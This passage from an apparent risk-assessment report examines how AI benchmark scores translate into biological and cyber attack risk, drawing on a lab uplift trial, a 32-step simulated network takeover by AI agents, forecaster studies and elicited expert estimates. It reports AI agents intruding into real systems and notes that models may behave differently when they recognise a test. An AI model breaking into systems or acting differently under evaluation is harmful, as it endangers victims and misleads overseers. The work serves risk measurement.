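After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that also accounts for differences in skill between participants. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the chance AI helps at all is about 86%.

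This estimate applies to one task, but an attack requires several. If AI multiplied success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, the combined factor would be 2.9. The model's estimate for the core sequence is only 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, because it is based on the AI group's results on those three tasks, including a slightly worse result in assembling DNA.

The same trial can also support very different upper limits, depending on whether a modeller uses its ratio or its difference. A standard 95% interval for the difference on the core sequence, calculated from the counts, runs from 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. This is some evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not reach the 10-point increase in Righetti's threshold, although his hypothetical trial lasts longer and covers a different task. Adding 7 points to Righetti's 1% baseline for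 graduates would give 8%, whereas multiplying it by 2.62 would give only 2.6%.

The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the trial with Zhang and colleagues' study and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The estimates of about 3.4 times at a computer and 1.4 times in a laboratory fit this view. But the two studies used different people and tasks, and their intervals are wide enough that the true effects could be much closer together.

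### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The AI group may have failed because its members lacked practical skill or because the AI models gave them bad advice. Better models could give better advice but might do little for practical skill, so the reason for the failure affects how long a discount based on this trial remains valid.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. Before the practical work, participants had to choose the right components and method, which they could do entirely at a computer. Sixty of the 77 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right components and method in their final attempt.

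Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so the practical work may have been less of an obstacle than it first seemed. If all 60 had made the right choices and then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task, or a third of the AI group. This estimate is probably too high, since people who choose correctly may also be more careful in the laboratory.

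According to Rodriguez and colleagues, AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle poorly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it is evidence about the advice, not about what novices do with it. Participants with GPT-5 could use it only for the last two weeks of the trial. No later randomised laboratory trial appears to have been published as of November 2026, though Active Site plans to repeat its own.

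*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that security professionals rely too much on novices' lack of laboratory experience as a barrier to misuse, because the simplest route requires only basic skills. The trial partly supports this argument. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, yet 55% of the internet-only group managed it. But few people in either group completed the next two tasks, even with all the equipment provided.

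The trial may also have been harder than a real attack in some ways and easier in others. METR points out that participants may have been slow to learn how to use the AI models well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped an AI model identify what had gone wrong. Real attackers could have better tools and more time to learn. But they would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine all the steps into one project, none of which the trial covered.

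### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests AI agents on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. This one represents a company's network and requires 32 steps to take over. Unlike a Cybench task, it tests whether an AI model can work through a long attack in which completing one step leads to the next problem.

The table shows results that Anterola and colleagues collected. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes.

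| AI model | Release | Average steps completed | Runs with all 32 steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first AI model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 runs in May. The average of 22 steps is probably from the April runs, because with six complete runs, the other four would have averaged only seven steps.

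High scores on isolated tasks did not guarantee success on the range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about half of Cybench by October 2025, but Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released the next month, never completed the 32-step attack. By mid-2026, the top Cybench score was about 93%, while the best model still failed 4 of 10 runs on the range.

In a long attack, small differences in reliability at each step greatly change how often it succeeds. If an AI model completed each of 32 independent steps 90% of the time, it would complete the whole attack in only 3% of runs. At 95% per step the figure would be 19%, and at 98% it would be 52%.

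The small number of runs leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval is about 7–65% for 3 successes in 10 and 26–88% for 6 in 10. Anterola and colleagues estimate that the models that never completed the attack have a success probability below 5%, but ten failures in a row are compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. The result also depends on how much computing the testers use. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

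### What the range leaves out

A real company may have people watching its network who can shut out an intruder partway through an attack. The range has no such defenders, so a mistake that could alert them doesn't end the attack. Every run uses the same route into the network, whereas a real attacker has to find one. The range also doesn't test whether an attacker who takes over the network can then get paid without being caught.

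SaferAI's ransomware estimates give some idea of how much these omissions could matter. For an AI with full marks on both benchmarks, multiplying the simulated experts' values gives a 13% chance that an attack succeeds technically. This is lower than the 30–60% success rate on the range, perhaps because the experts had to consider real defences. The experts may also have underestimated AI, or the results may differ because ransomware and taking over a network are different tasks. Only tests against defended networks could separate these explanations.

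The range can also understate the risk, because the AI model works alone. A skilled criminal could help it past the step where it gets stuck, or keep paying for more attempts. A trial with human participants addresses part of this problem. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which UK AISI commissioned, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. Like the laboratory trial, this one measured success rates both with and without AI, which the range cannot do. But the challenges were not attacks on a defended company.

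### Intrusions into real systems

Some evidence comes from outside simulations. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a system of AI agents that found 203 confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. The skill of finding vulnerabilities therefore clearly carries over from tests to real programs, but using them to break into a defended network would take further steps.

In 2026, AI agents also broke into real systems, including those of Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal evaluation. Hugging Face had real defences and nobody had designed its systems to be solvable, so the discount on cyber test results must be less than 100%, even for attacks on real organisations.

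Such incidents don't give a success rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many systems the agents tried and failed to enter. Three intrusions could come from ten attempts or ten thousand. The publicly known successes are also not a random sample, because victims may never notice a careful intruder and companies may report only serious cases.

The conditions also differ from those of ordinary crime. Agents in a developer's evaluation can have far more computing power than a criminal, and may run without the safeguards on a public model. They also don't have to demand a ransom, hide money or avoid arrest. A modeller can use the incidents to set the pass-through above zero, but needs other evidence to choose between 0.1 and 0.9.

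### A cyber trend and a biological patchwork

Anterola and colleagues wanted to find capability thresholds that all AI companies could share. For cyber, they propose stronger safeguards once an AI model completes the whole attack on the range at a fixed token budget. They require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, but under their method a single success meets this condition.

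The researchers couldn't propose a usable threshold for biology. No single biological test covers a whole attack, still has room for higher scores, and has been checked by several organisations. There are also almost no modern biological attacks to compare estimates with. For cyberattacks, incident reports can at least show that an estimate of attempts or damage is badly wrong.

The available results for biology are mixed. AI models have reached the top of the scale on written questions about planning an attack. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from about 30% for GPT-4o to 52% for GPT-5.5. In Anthropic's trials with experts, access to Opus 4 multiplied scores for written protocols by 1.82 and access to Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but the company judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues warn that these trials are small and that an AI model may perform differently if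 it recognises a test.

Cyber differs from biology less sharply than they suggest. They describe success on the range as rising regularly with model capability, but the regular rise in their data comes from giving the same model a larger token budget. A newer model, GPT-5.3 Codex, completed no more steps than Opus 4.5 had three months earlier. Part of the unevenness in the biological results also comes from comparing trials that measured written answers with trials that measured plans or laboratory work.

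Anterola and colleagues explain the biological pattern by treating an attack as a chain of stages. AI helps most with information, while other stages depend on materials, equipment and practical skill. They argue that large gains in information may therefore have little effect on the chance of a successful attack. This is true of the absolute change but not the relative change, because doubling the chance of success at one stage still doubles the overall chance. They also expect the physical barriers to weaken as laboratories become more automated.

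For skilled criminal groups, their own cyber calculation takes the probability of success from the range without a discount, as if simulated and real attacks succeeded equally often. They estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in global harm, but describe their inputs as illustrative. About 73% of that harm comes from phishing, fraudulent emails and common malware, which the range doesn't test.

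### Which discounts the data constrain

The laboratory trial limits one biological discount fairly well. With b at 0.4, the interval of −10 to +7 percentage points for the core sequence gives a pass-through between about −0.3 and 0.2. This means at least 80% of the performance on the Virology Capabilities Test did not carry over to novices completing three laboratory tasks in eight weeks. A different benchmark would give a different figure, and the limit applies only to AI models from mid-2025.

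Mythos Preview's results provide a rough cyber equivalent. The model solved 73% of UK AISI's expert-level competition tasks and completed 30–60% of its attacks on the cyber range. For an attacker with no skill of their own, p0 is zero, so the pass-through is 0.4 to 0.8 and the discount is 0.2 to 0.6. These estimates would be wider if they included the uncertainty from having only ten runs.

These figures compare novices using AI in 2025 with an AI model working alone in 2026, so they are weak evidence for a larger discount in biology. Opus 4.5, which is closer in time to the laboratory trial, completed none of its 15 runs, so in late 2025 the same calculation would have given a discount of nearly 100% in cyber too. Five months later, the discount was much smaller. The laboratory result could go out of date just as quickly, or it could last if practical skill is the main obstacle.

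In biology, the data set almost no upper or lower limit on the remaining gap between the trials and a real attack. Righetti's factor for operational success, for example, still depends on judgement. In cyber, the real intrusions show that some capability carries over to attacks on real defences, but how much carries over is also a judgement. A modeller who applies the 80% laboratory discount to the AI models of late 2026 also assumes that better advice has not yet changed what novices can do.

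## How reliable the experts' conversions are

Researchers can compare an expert's estimate with other experts' estimates (agreement), with the same expert's other answers (internal consistency), or with an outcome (accuracy). Only the comparison with an outcome shows whether a conversion is right, because wrong estimates can also agree with each other or be internally consistent.

The most important outcomes are too rare to be much use for testing the experts' estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk survey, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. It would take about 250 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. The experts in the worm survey put the annual chance of a major attack at 12% without the AI capability and 41% with it, so eight years without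 a major attack would be enough. Most published checks therefore measure agreement and consistency rather than accuracy. The best test of accuracy so far comes from a set of forecasts of the laboratory trial.

### Agreement among the cyber experts

SaferAI's nine experts gave a range around every best guess. Murray and colleagues used these ranges to test whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the group's mean. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. An expert with a correlation of 0.8 usually gave wider ranges for guesses further from the mean, while at 0.08 the two were almost unrelated.

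This matters because the simulation of annual losses uses the experts' ranges as given and picks each expert equally often. If one expert gives a narrow range far from the others', about a ninth of the simulated results fall in a narrow band away from the rest. That expert may be overconfident, or may know something the others don't. Murray and colleagues point out that the whole group could be far from the truth. The correlation can also be high just because the estimates are on different scales. Ransoms in dollars have wider ranges and larger gaps between experts than probabilities do because the numbers are bigger, so mixing the two raises the correlation unless the researchers rescale them first.

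The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues think this partly reflects real uncertainty about what very capable AI would mean for crime, but they note that a probability cannot exceed 1. A step with a baseline probability of 60% can improve by a factor of 1.67 at most, whereas the number of ransomware groups has no such limit. The experts therefore had less room to disagree about probabilities, so their closer agreement is weaker support for the conversion than it seems.

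Some of the disagreement came from different beliefs about how attacks work. Some experts argued that an intruder's success in gaining administrator rights depends on how the victim has set up its defences, so AI would help only if it could find new flaws. Others thought that most small firms have poor defences, and that AI would help intruders work faster and with less chance of detection. An intruder can reach other computers by exploiting a flaw or tricking an employee. A fairly weak AI model might help to trick an employee but not to exploit a flaw, yet the experts had to give one probability covering both methods.

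The experts also differed in which criminals they had in mind. AI that helps only the weaker ransomware groups raises the average success rate only slightly if those groups carry out few of the attacks. Better data on how many attacks each group carries out could settle that point. SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* also reports a more basic doubt that such data would not settle, which is that some experts questioned whether the benchmark task was relevant to the attack step at all.

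Forecasters can also agree on a total while disagreeing about what AI would change. Halstead and Righetti found that forecasters broadly agreed on the order of magnitude of the worm risk but disagreed strongly about how willing states are to attack and how capable mid-level attackers are. Multiplying the experts' median baseline values gives the largest state teams a 32% annual chance of launching a major attack and criminal teams of ten almost no chance. The superforecasters' values give the state teams 5% and the criminal teams 11%. If AI helped criminal teams write exploits, the superforecasters' total would therefore rise much more than the experts'.

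### Answers that do not fit together

One of SaferAI's nine experts gave a value that was a third of the baseline. Taken literally, this means AI would make attackers much less effective. Murray and colleagues think the expert may have ignored the baseline. Because the risk factors multiply, if one factor is a third of what the expert meant, the estimated loss is also a third of what it should be in every simulation run that uses that expert at that benchmark level.

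Another expert gave the same answer for all five tasks on one risk factor, so a higher benchmark score would not change that estimate. This could be carelessness, but it could also be a reasonable view. An expert who thinks that company policy determines ransom payments has no reason to expect larger ransoms when AI solves harder hacking tasks. If the repeated answer equals the baseline, the expert expects no uplift from a model that solves any of the five tasks. If it is higher, the expert thinks a model that solves the easiest task already gives attackers all the help they will get.

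The choice of tasks affects the conversion too. The experts' estimates rose more steeply across the BountyBench tasks than across the Cybench tasks. BountyBench may be more relevant to its risk factors, or its five tasks may cover a wider range of difficulty. If the range of difficulty is the reason, the same experts would have produced a steeper curve from a selection of Cybench tasks that covered a wider range.

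### Simulated experts

The nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, more than nine people could provide. Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Each prompt describes one expert, the risk factor and its baseline, and a benchmark task. The language model first breaks the task into steps and assesses their difficulty. It then reasons about what an AI model at that level could do, makes a first estimate, considers what its range would imply, and gives a final answer. Murray and colleagues used only one round because a second did not noticeably improve the estimates. One human expert reviewed all the results for implausible values.

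The researchers tested the method by comparing the simulated experts with the human ones in the ransomware scenario. They treated the human answers as correct, so the test measures agreement rather than accuracy. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. The simulated estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%.

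The 6% difference is less impressive than it sounds, because both groups started from the same baseline. For lateral movement (reaching other computers), the baseline is 65% and the simulated experts' estimate at full marks is 71%, so repeating the baseline would come within 9% of that estimate. If the simulated estimate was within 6% of the human one, the human estimate could be from 67% to 76%. The pass-through would then be between 0.06 and 0.30, compared with 0.18 for the simulated experts. The two groups could therefore nearly agree on the probability and still differ threefold on how much AI helps.

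The simulated experts also differed less from each other than the humans did. This could be genuine agreement, or the personas may be too similar to produce a real range of opinion. Their estimates sometimes fell when the task got harder, which is inconsistent because they were told in the prompt that the AI model can solve the named task and all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model may have responded to how relevant the task looked, or may have judged its difficulty better than they did when ranking the tasks. The human experts' smoother curves do not prove that their judgement was better, because the humans saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising answers.

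In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the simulated estimates imply that the AI models of 2025 would reduce the expected damage. According to the language model's explanations, AI tools can mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the reduction comes from the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. In the earlier example, a best guess of 200 attempts a year with limits of 75 and 1,000 had a mean of 313. If a simulated expert keeps that best guess but gives limits of 150 and 250, the mean falls by 36% to 200, even though the expert's best guess is that AI makes no difference to the number of attempts.

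### More favourable results from Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, report better results for simulated experts. Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI study. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, read an anonymous summary of the group's reasoning, and revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz had language models play both the experts and the mediator who writes the summary. For the cyber questions, they adapted SaferAI's five personas: a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

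Lorenz and Fritz first tested the simulated experts against published benchmark scores. They hid one AI agent's score and asked the experts to estimate it from the other agents' scores and descriptions. On three cyber benchmarks, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98 for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two, which suggests that the estimates depended on relevant information. The experts' ranges were less reliable and contained the true score only 39–80% of the time.

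This does test accuracy, but the simulated experts predicted one test score from other test scores, whereas a risk model requires predicting real attacks from test scores. A language model could be excellent at the first task and bad at the second because it has little information about how criminals behave.

The second test treated human experts' answers as correct, including those from both SaferAI studies. In the pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Lorenz and Fritz count this as close agreement. But GPT-5.1 must then have differed from group B by at least 11.6 points on average, and nobody knows which group was right.

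In the nine-expert study, the simulated experts again came close to the humans on probabilities but not on the number of attackers and attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the humans for the most capable AI models, whereas SaferAI's simulated experts tended to give lower ones, so the direction of the error seems to depend on which language model simulates the experts. Lorenz and Fritz found that two personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 points per task in the first round, while the same persona on two language models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the differences were 0.5 and 4.4, which makes five personas on one language model a poor substitute for five independent experts.

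Lorenz and Fritz also traced one large gap to the wording of a question. The question was about the average ransom among victims who pay, $550,000, but four of the five experts simulated by each language model started from the average over all victims, $165,000. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every capability level. Opus 4.1's estimates started close to the human median but rose to 1.7 times that median at the highest level.

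The lower figure is 70% below the higher one, the same as the largest gap SaferAI found between its simulated and human experts. It is also close to one human expert's estimate, which was a third of the baseline. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that some apparent disagreements about AI are really disagreements about what the question means. Researchers can reword a question and ask simulated experts again, which they can rarely afford to do with a human panel. This makes simulated experts useful for finding unclear questions, even if their answers are not reliable enough to replace human ones.

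### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

Before the results of the laboratory trial came out, 77 people predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the forecasts with the results. The table shows the median forecasts and the differences and ratios calculated from them.

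| Group | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and the virologists were furthest off, despite knowing the work best. However, the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

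The virologists were wrong mainly about how many novices would succeed at all. Their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, which is closer to the actual ratio than the superforecasters' 2.0. The virologists' forecast would therefore have been more useful for a risk model that multiplies a separately estimated baseline by an uplift ratio. But with only nine successes in the trial, the data don't rule out a true doubling. The data show much more clearly that all three groups overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI.

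With a benchmark score of 0.4, as in the earlier calculation, the overall median forecasts imply a pass-through of 0.43, and the superforecasters' medians imply 0.22. The trial's results imply a pass-through of at most about 0.2, so the typical forecaster expected at least twice as much of the benchmark performance to carry over as did. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of an elicited conversion, although it covers only one task sequence and one generation of AI models.

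Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and gave new estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. An outbreak counted as major if it killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage, whether it was accidental or deliberate. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

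The outbreak forecasts also became more alike. Forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial results, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything about the risk.

### From a fivefold uplift to a doubled risk

Parry and colleagues then asked how the forecasters would react to a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer AI models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would thus roughly double the forecast risk.

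Elasticity measures this relationship as the percentage change in the final risk for a 1% change in an input. For large changes, it is the ratio of the logarithms:

elasticity = ln(2) / ln(5) ≈ 0.43

A 1% increase in novices' success would therefore raise the outbreak risk by about 0.43%. With the unrounded medians, the increase would be 0.53%. If every outbreak depended on novices succeeding in a laboratory, and nothing else changed, the risk would rise by 1%.

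A lower value makes sense because, as in the institute's earlier survey, the total includes outbreaks that don't depend on novices. Suppose one third of the 0.3% depends on novices and rises in proportion to their success, while the rest stays the same. A fivefold increase in their success would then raise the total to 0.7%, which matches the forecast. A tenfold increase, to 50% of novices, would raise it to 1.2%, close to the 1.3% the forecasters gave for that case. This split fits both answers, but other explanations could too. For example, the forecasters may have expected AI that helps novices this much to help trained biologists as well.

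The forecasters reacted less strongly to the real trial than to the hypothetical one. The success rate with AI was about a fifth of what they had predicted. With an elasticity of 0.43, that shortfall should have halved their risk estimate, from 0.3% to about 0.15%, but the median fell only to 0.2%. This may be reasonable, because a trial with AI models from 2025 is weaker evidence about 2028 than a trial with newer ones. The forecasters lowered their estimates of an outbreak much less than their estimates of whether novices could complete the whole process of making a virus.

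### Capability dates that were too late

Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, but they underestimated how quickly it would improve on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most surveyed experts expected AI to reach the listed capabilities between 2030 and 2040. One of these was matching the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI's o3 had already done by April 2025. The institute thinks AI has probably also reached another, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

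The worm survey has a similar problem. The median expert expected AI to enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write elite exploits by 2031, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because of Claude Mythos, although they don't think AI has reached that threshold yet.

The experts' conversions could be right despite these errors about dates, because a conversion estimates the risk once AI has reached a capability, regardless of when that happens. For example, an expert who expected AI to match the top virologists in 2035 may be right that the annual risk of an epidemic is 1.5% once it does. The mistake about the date makes the expert's overall forecast for 2028 too low, because that forecast gives too little weight to the 1.5%.

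However, the reason for the mistake affects whether the 1.5% still applies. Experts may have expected a late date because they thought an AI model would need a deep practical understanding of laboratory work to match top virologists. If the model that met the survey's condition got its score without that understanding, it is less dangerous than the one the experts imagined, and the 1.5% is too high for it.

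The laboratory trial somewhat supports this explanation. It took place after o3 had matched the top team, yet novices with AI did no better on the core tasks than novices without it. This result is a reason to lower the 1.5% figure, but it is unclear by how much, because the figure also covers skilled attackers and AI models released before 2028.

Repeating the trial would test another set of forecasts. After seeing the first results, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If AI again improves faster than forecasters expect, the success rate could reach the hypothetical 25% much sooner than these forecasts imply. That would show that the forecasts of laboratory success were too low, but it wouldn't show whether 0.7% is the right estimate of the outbreak risk.

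## How strongly the final risk estimate depends on the conversion

A wrong conversion distorts some risk estimates far more than others, depending mainly on how many risk factors share the mistake and how often attackers already succeed without AI.

### A discount on every step

Taking logarithms turns the risk equation from a product into a sum:

ln(risk) = ln(x₁) + ln(x₂) + … + ln(xₙ)

where each x is a risk factor. Every factor therefore has an elasticity of one, whether it is the number of attackers, the success rate of one step or the damage per attack. If a modeller multiplies n factors by the same number d, the risk changes by a factor of

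dⁿ

Halving the success rate at a single bottleneck halves the estimated risk, but halving the success rate at each of five steps cuts the estimate 32-fold. If another modeller divided the same attack into ten steps and halved the success rate at each, the estimate would fall 1,024-fold. A flat discount per step therefore makes the estimate depend on how finely the modeller divides the attack, which has nothing to do with the AI model.

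### A discount on the uplift

Applying the discount only to the uplift makes the estimate less sensitive, because the attackers keep the success rate they had without AI. Suppose an attack has five steps, attackers without AI have a 50% chance of succeeding at each one, and an AI model has a perfect score on the relevant benchmark. The table shows, for different pass-through values, the whole attack's chance of success divided by its chance without AI.

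| Pass-through | Success per affected step | AI affects one step | AI affects all five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 2 | 32 |

Raising the pass-through from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the estimate by a quarter if AI affects one step, and triples it if AI affects all five. For small changes, the elasticity of the overall success probability with respect to a shared pass-through is the sum, over the affected steps, of

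(p1 − p0) / p1

With five steps, this comes to 0.83 at a pass-through of 0.2 and 1.67 at 0.5, so the estimate is more sensitive to the conversion when the modeller assumes more of the test performance carries over.

The baseline success rate matters as much as the number of steps. If attackers without AI complete a step only 1% of the time, a pass-through of 0.2 raises their success rate to 21%, and 0.5 raises it to about 50%. Those are increases of about 21 and 50 times, compared with 1.2 and 1.5 times for a step that starts at 50%. The conversion therefore has the most influence where people without AI almost always fail, as Righetti assumes science graduates do in the laboratory. In SaferAI's scenario of ransomware against smaller firms, the five technical steps that AI affects start at 50–80%, so the conversion has much less room to raise them.

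When the AI scores full marks, the simulated experts' values for those five steps multiply the attackers' chance of success by 2.1. If the uplift at every step were half as large, the factor would be 1.5, and if it were twice as large, 3.8. A fourfold difference in the conversion therefore changes the estimated success rate by a factor of 2.6. The added risk varies more, about sixfold, because it excludes the baseline risk, which the conversion doesn't affect.

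### Errors that the steps share

These examples change every step in the same direction. If the errors were independent, a pass-through that is too high at one step would often be offset by one that is too low at another. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of each factor. With n factors, the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of the total is

√n × σ if the errors are independent, and n × σ if they are identical

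With five steps, the shared error is 2.2 times as wide on the logarithmic scale.

In the five-step example, suppose a modeller thinks the pass-through is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5. If the same value applies to every step, the risk is either 2.5 or 7.6 times the baseline. If each step's value is independent, there is a 63% chance that the risk is between 3.9 and 4.9 times the baseline and only a 6% chance that it is at either extreme. The average risk is also higher when all steps share the same value, at 5.0 times the baseline instead of 4.5.

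Shared errors are likely in practice. The two groups of experts in SaferAI's pilot disagreed about whether skill at competition puzzles is useful evidence about real attacks, and whichever group is wrong would probably be wrong about many steps at once. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by using one expert's answers throughout each run of the simulation. But an expert can also be unsure of their own general view. As described, the method draws a value from that expert's range for each step independently, so a high value at one step doesn't make a high value at the next more likely. If the expert's doubt is about the benchmark as a whole, the resulting range for the total is too narrow.

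### Totals in the nine cyber scenarios

Murray and colleagues compare the expected annual loss at baseline with the loss if attackers fully used the best AI models of October 2025, and with the loss if they fully used a model that solves every task in both benchmarks. The expected loss is above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the October 2025 models, and the estimates are significantly higher still with the model that solves every task. Most of these results rely on simulated experts.

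The largest increase with late-2025 AI is in the scenario where amateurs use phishing to alter invoices. The simulated experts reasoned that AI can already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. Across the nine scenarios, however, uplift has no clear relationship to the attackers' skill.

Murray and colleagues also separate the change in attackers' success rate from the change in the number of attacks. The AI of late 2025 improves the success rate in seven scenarios, all except data theft and espionage. In the data-theft scenario, total risk still rises because there are more attacks. Discounting only the success probability would not account for that increase.

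The conversion need not be smooth. In the scenario of sabotage at a large electricity company, the simulated experts judged that the AI of late 2025 could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a model that solved every benchmark task probably could. Misplacing a model on the benchmark scale would then change the risk estimate a great deal near the point where this help begins, and little elsewhere.

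In the one scenario that human experts also estimated, ransomware against smaller firms, their answers imply an increase in total risk that can be more than ten times as large as the one implied by the simulated experts' answers. The gaps in the probabilities are too small to explain this difference. Even if the humans' values were 15% higher (the largest gap for any probability) at all five technical steps, the total would only double. If the simulated experts' values were 70% lower (the largest gap for any quantity) for both the number of groups and the number of attempts, those two factors alone would reduce the total by a factor of 11.

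The conversions that matter most in this scenario may therefore be the ones a pass-through doesn't apply to. Even with better evidence about how often AI completes a technical step, most of the gap between the two groups would remain if they still disagreed about how many criminals AI would attract and how often those criminals would attack.

The human estimates also have a longer upper tail. Their mean lies above the interquartile range, so more than three quarters of the simulated results fall below the mean. The average increase that Murray and colleagues report therefore depends heavily on a minority of runs with very large losses.

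### Why no single factor stands out

To find out which risk factors cause the increase, Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among several contributors. The method considers every order in which the factors could change from their baseline values to their values with AI, and credits each factor with the average change it makes across those orders.

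In a product, a factor's contribution normally depends on the order. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and triples their success rate, so the risk becomes six times the baseline. If the number of attackers changes first, it adds an amount equal to the baseline. If it changes second, it adds three times as much. Murray and colleagues avoid this by working with logarithms, where doubling the attackers always adds ln(2). The share of factor i is then

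ln(rᵢ) / (|ln(r₁)| + |ln(r₂)| + … + |ln(rₙ)|)

where each r is a factor's mean with AI divided by its baseline mean. In the example, the number of attackers accounts for 39% of the increase and the success rate for 61%. A factor that falls gets a negative share.

Across the nine scenarios, none of the four main factors is consistently the most important. The same factor can cause most of the increase in risk in one scenario and reduce the risk in another. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor, and the simulated experts mention limited infrastructure and a greater risk of police detection in their explanations. The attack steps that contribute most are execution, impact, initial access, lateral movement and privilege escalation, but again there is no consistent pattern.

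These shares show how much of a change each factor accounts for, but not how large the change is. Their absolute values add up to 100% whether AI raises the expected loss by 5% or tenfold, so a factor can have a large share even in a scenario where AI barely changes the expected loss.

Uncertainty requires a different measure, because a factor can rise a lot with AI and still be well known. Murray and colleagues use Borgonovo's delta index, which compares the distribution of total risk before and after someone learns the exact value of one factor. In its standard form, the index is

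δ = ½ × E[∫ |f(y) − f(y | x)| dy]

where f(y) is the distribution of total risk, f(y | x) is the distribution once the factor has the known value x, and E is the average over all possible values of x. The index is zero if learning the factor would change nothing.

The four factors have similar indices, and no single one explains most of the uncertainty. This is partly expected, because the factors are multiplied together and the same proportional error in any of them has the same effect. The sampling method probably evens out the indices further. Each run uses one expert's answers for every factor, so a very high number of attackers suggests which expert the simulation picked, and therefore gives some information about the other factors.

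Neither analysis has a separate input for how much benchmark performance carries over to real attacks, so it doesn't receive a share or an index. But it affects all four factors, so one belief about the benchmarks could cause much of the uncertainty even though no single factor dominates.

### How two scenarios fell below the baseline

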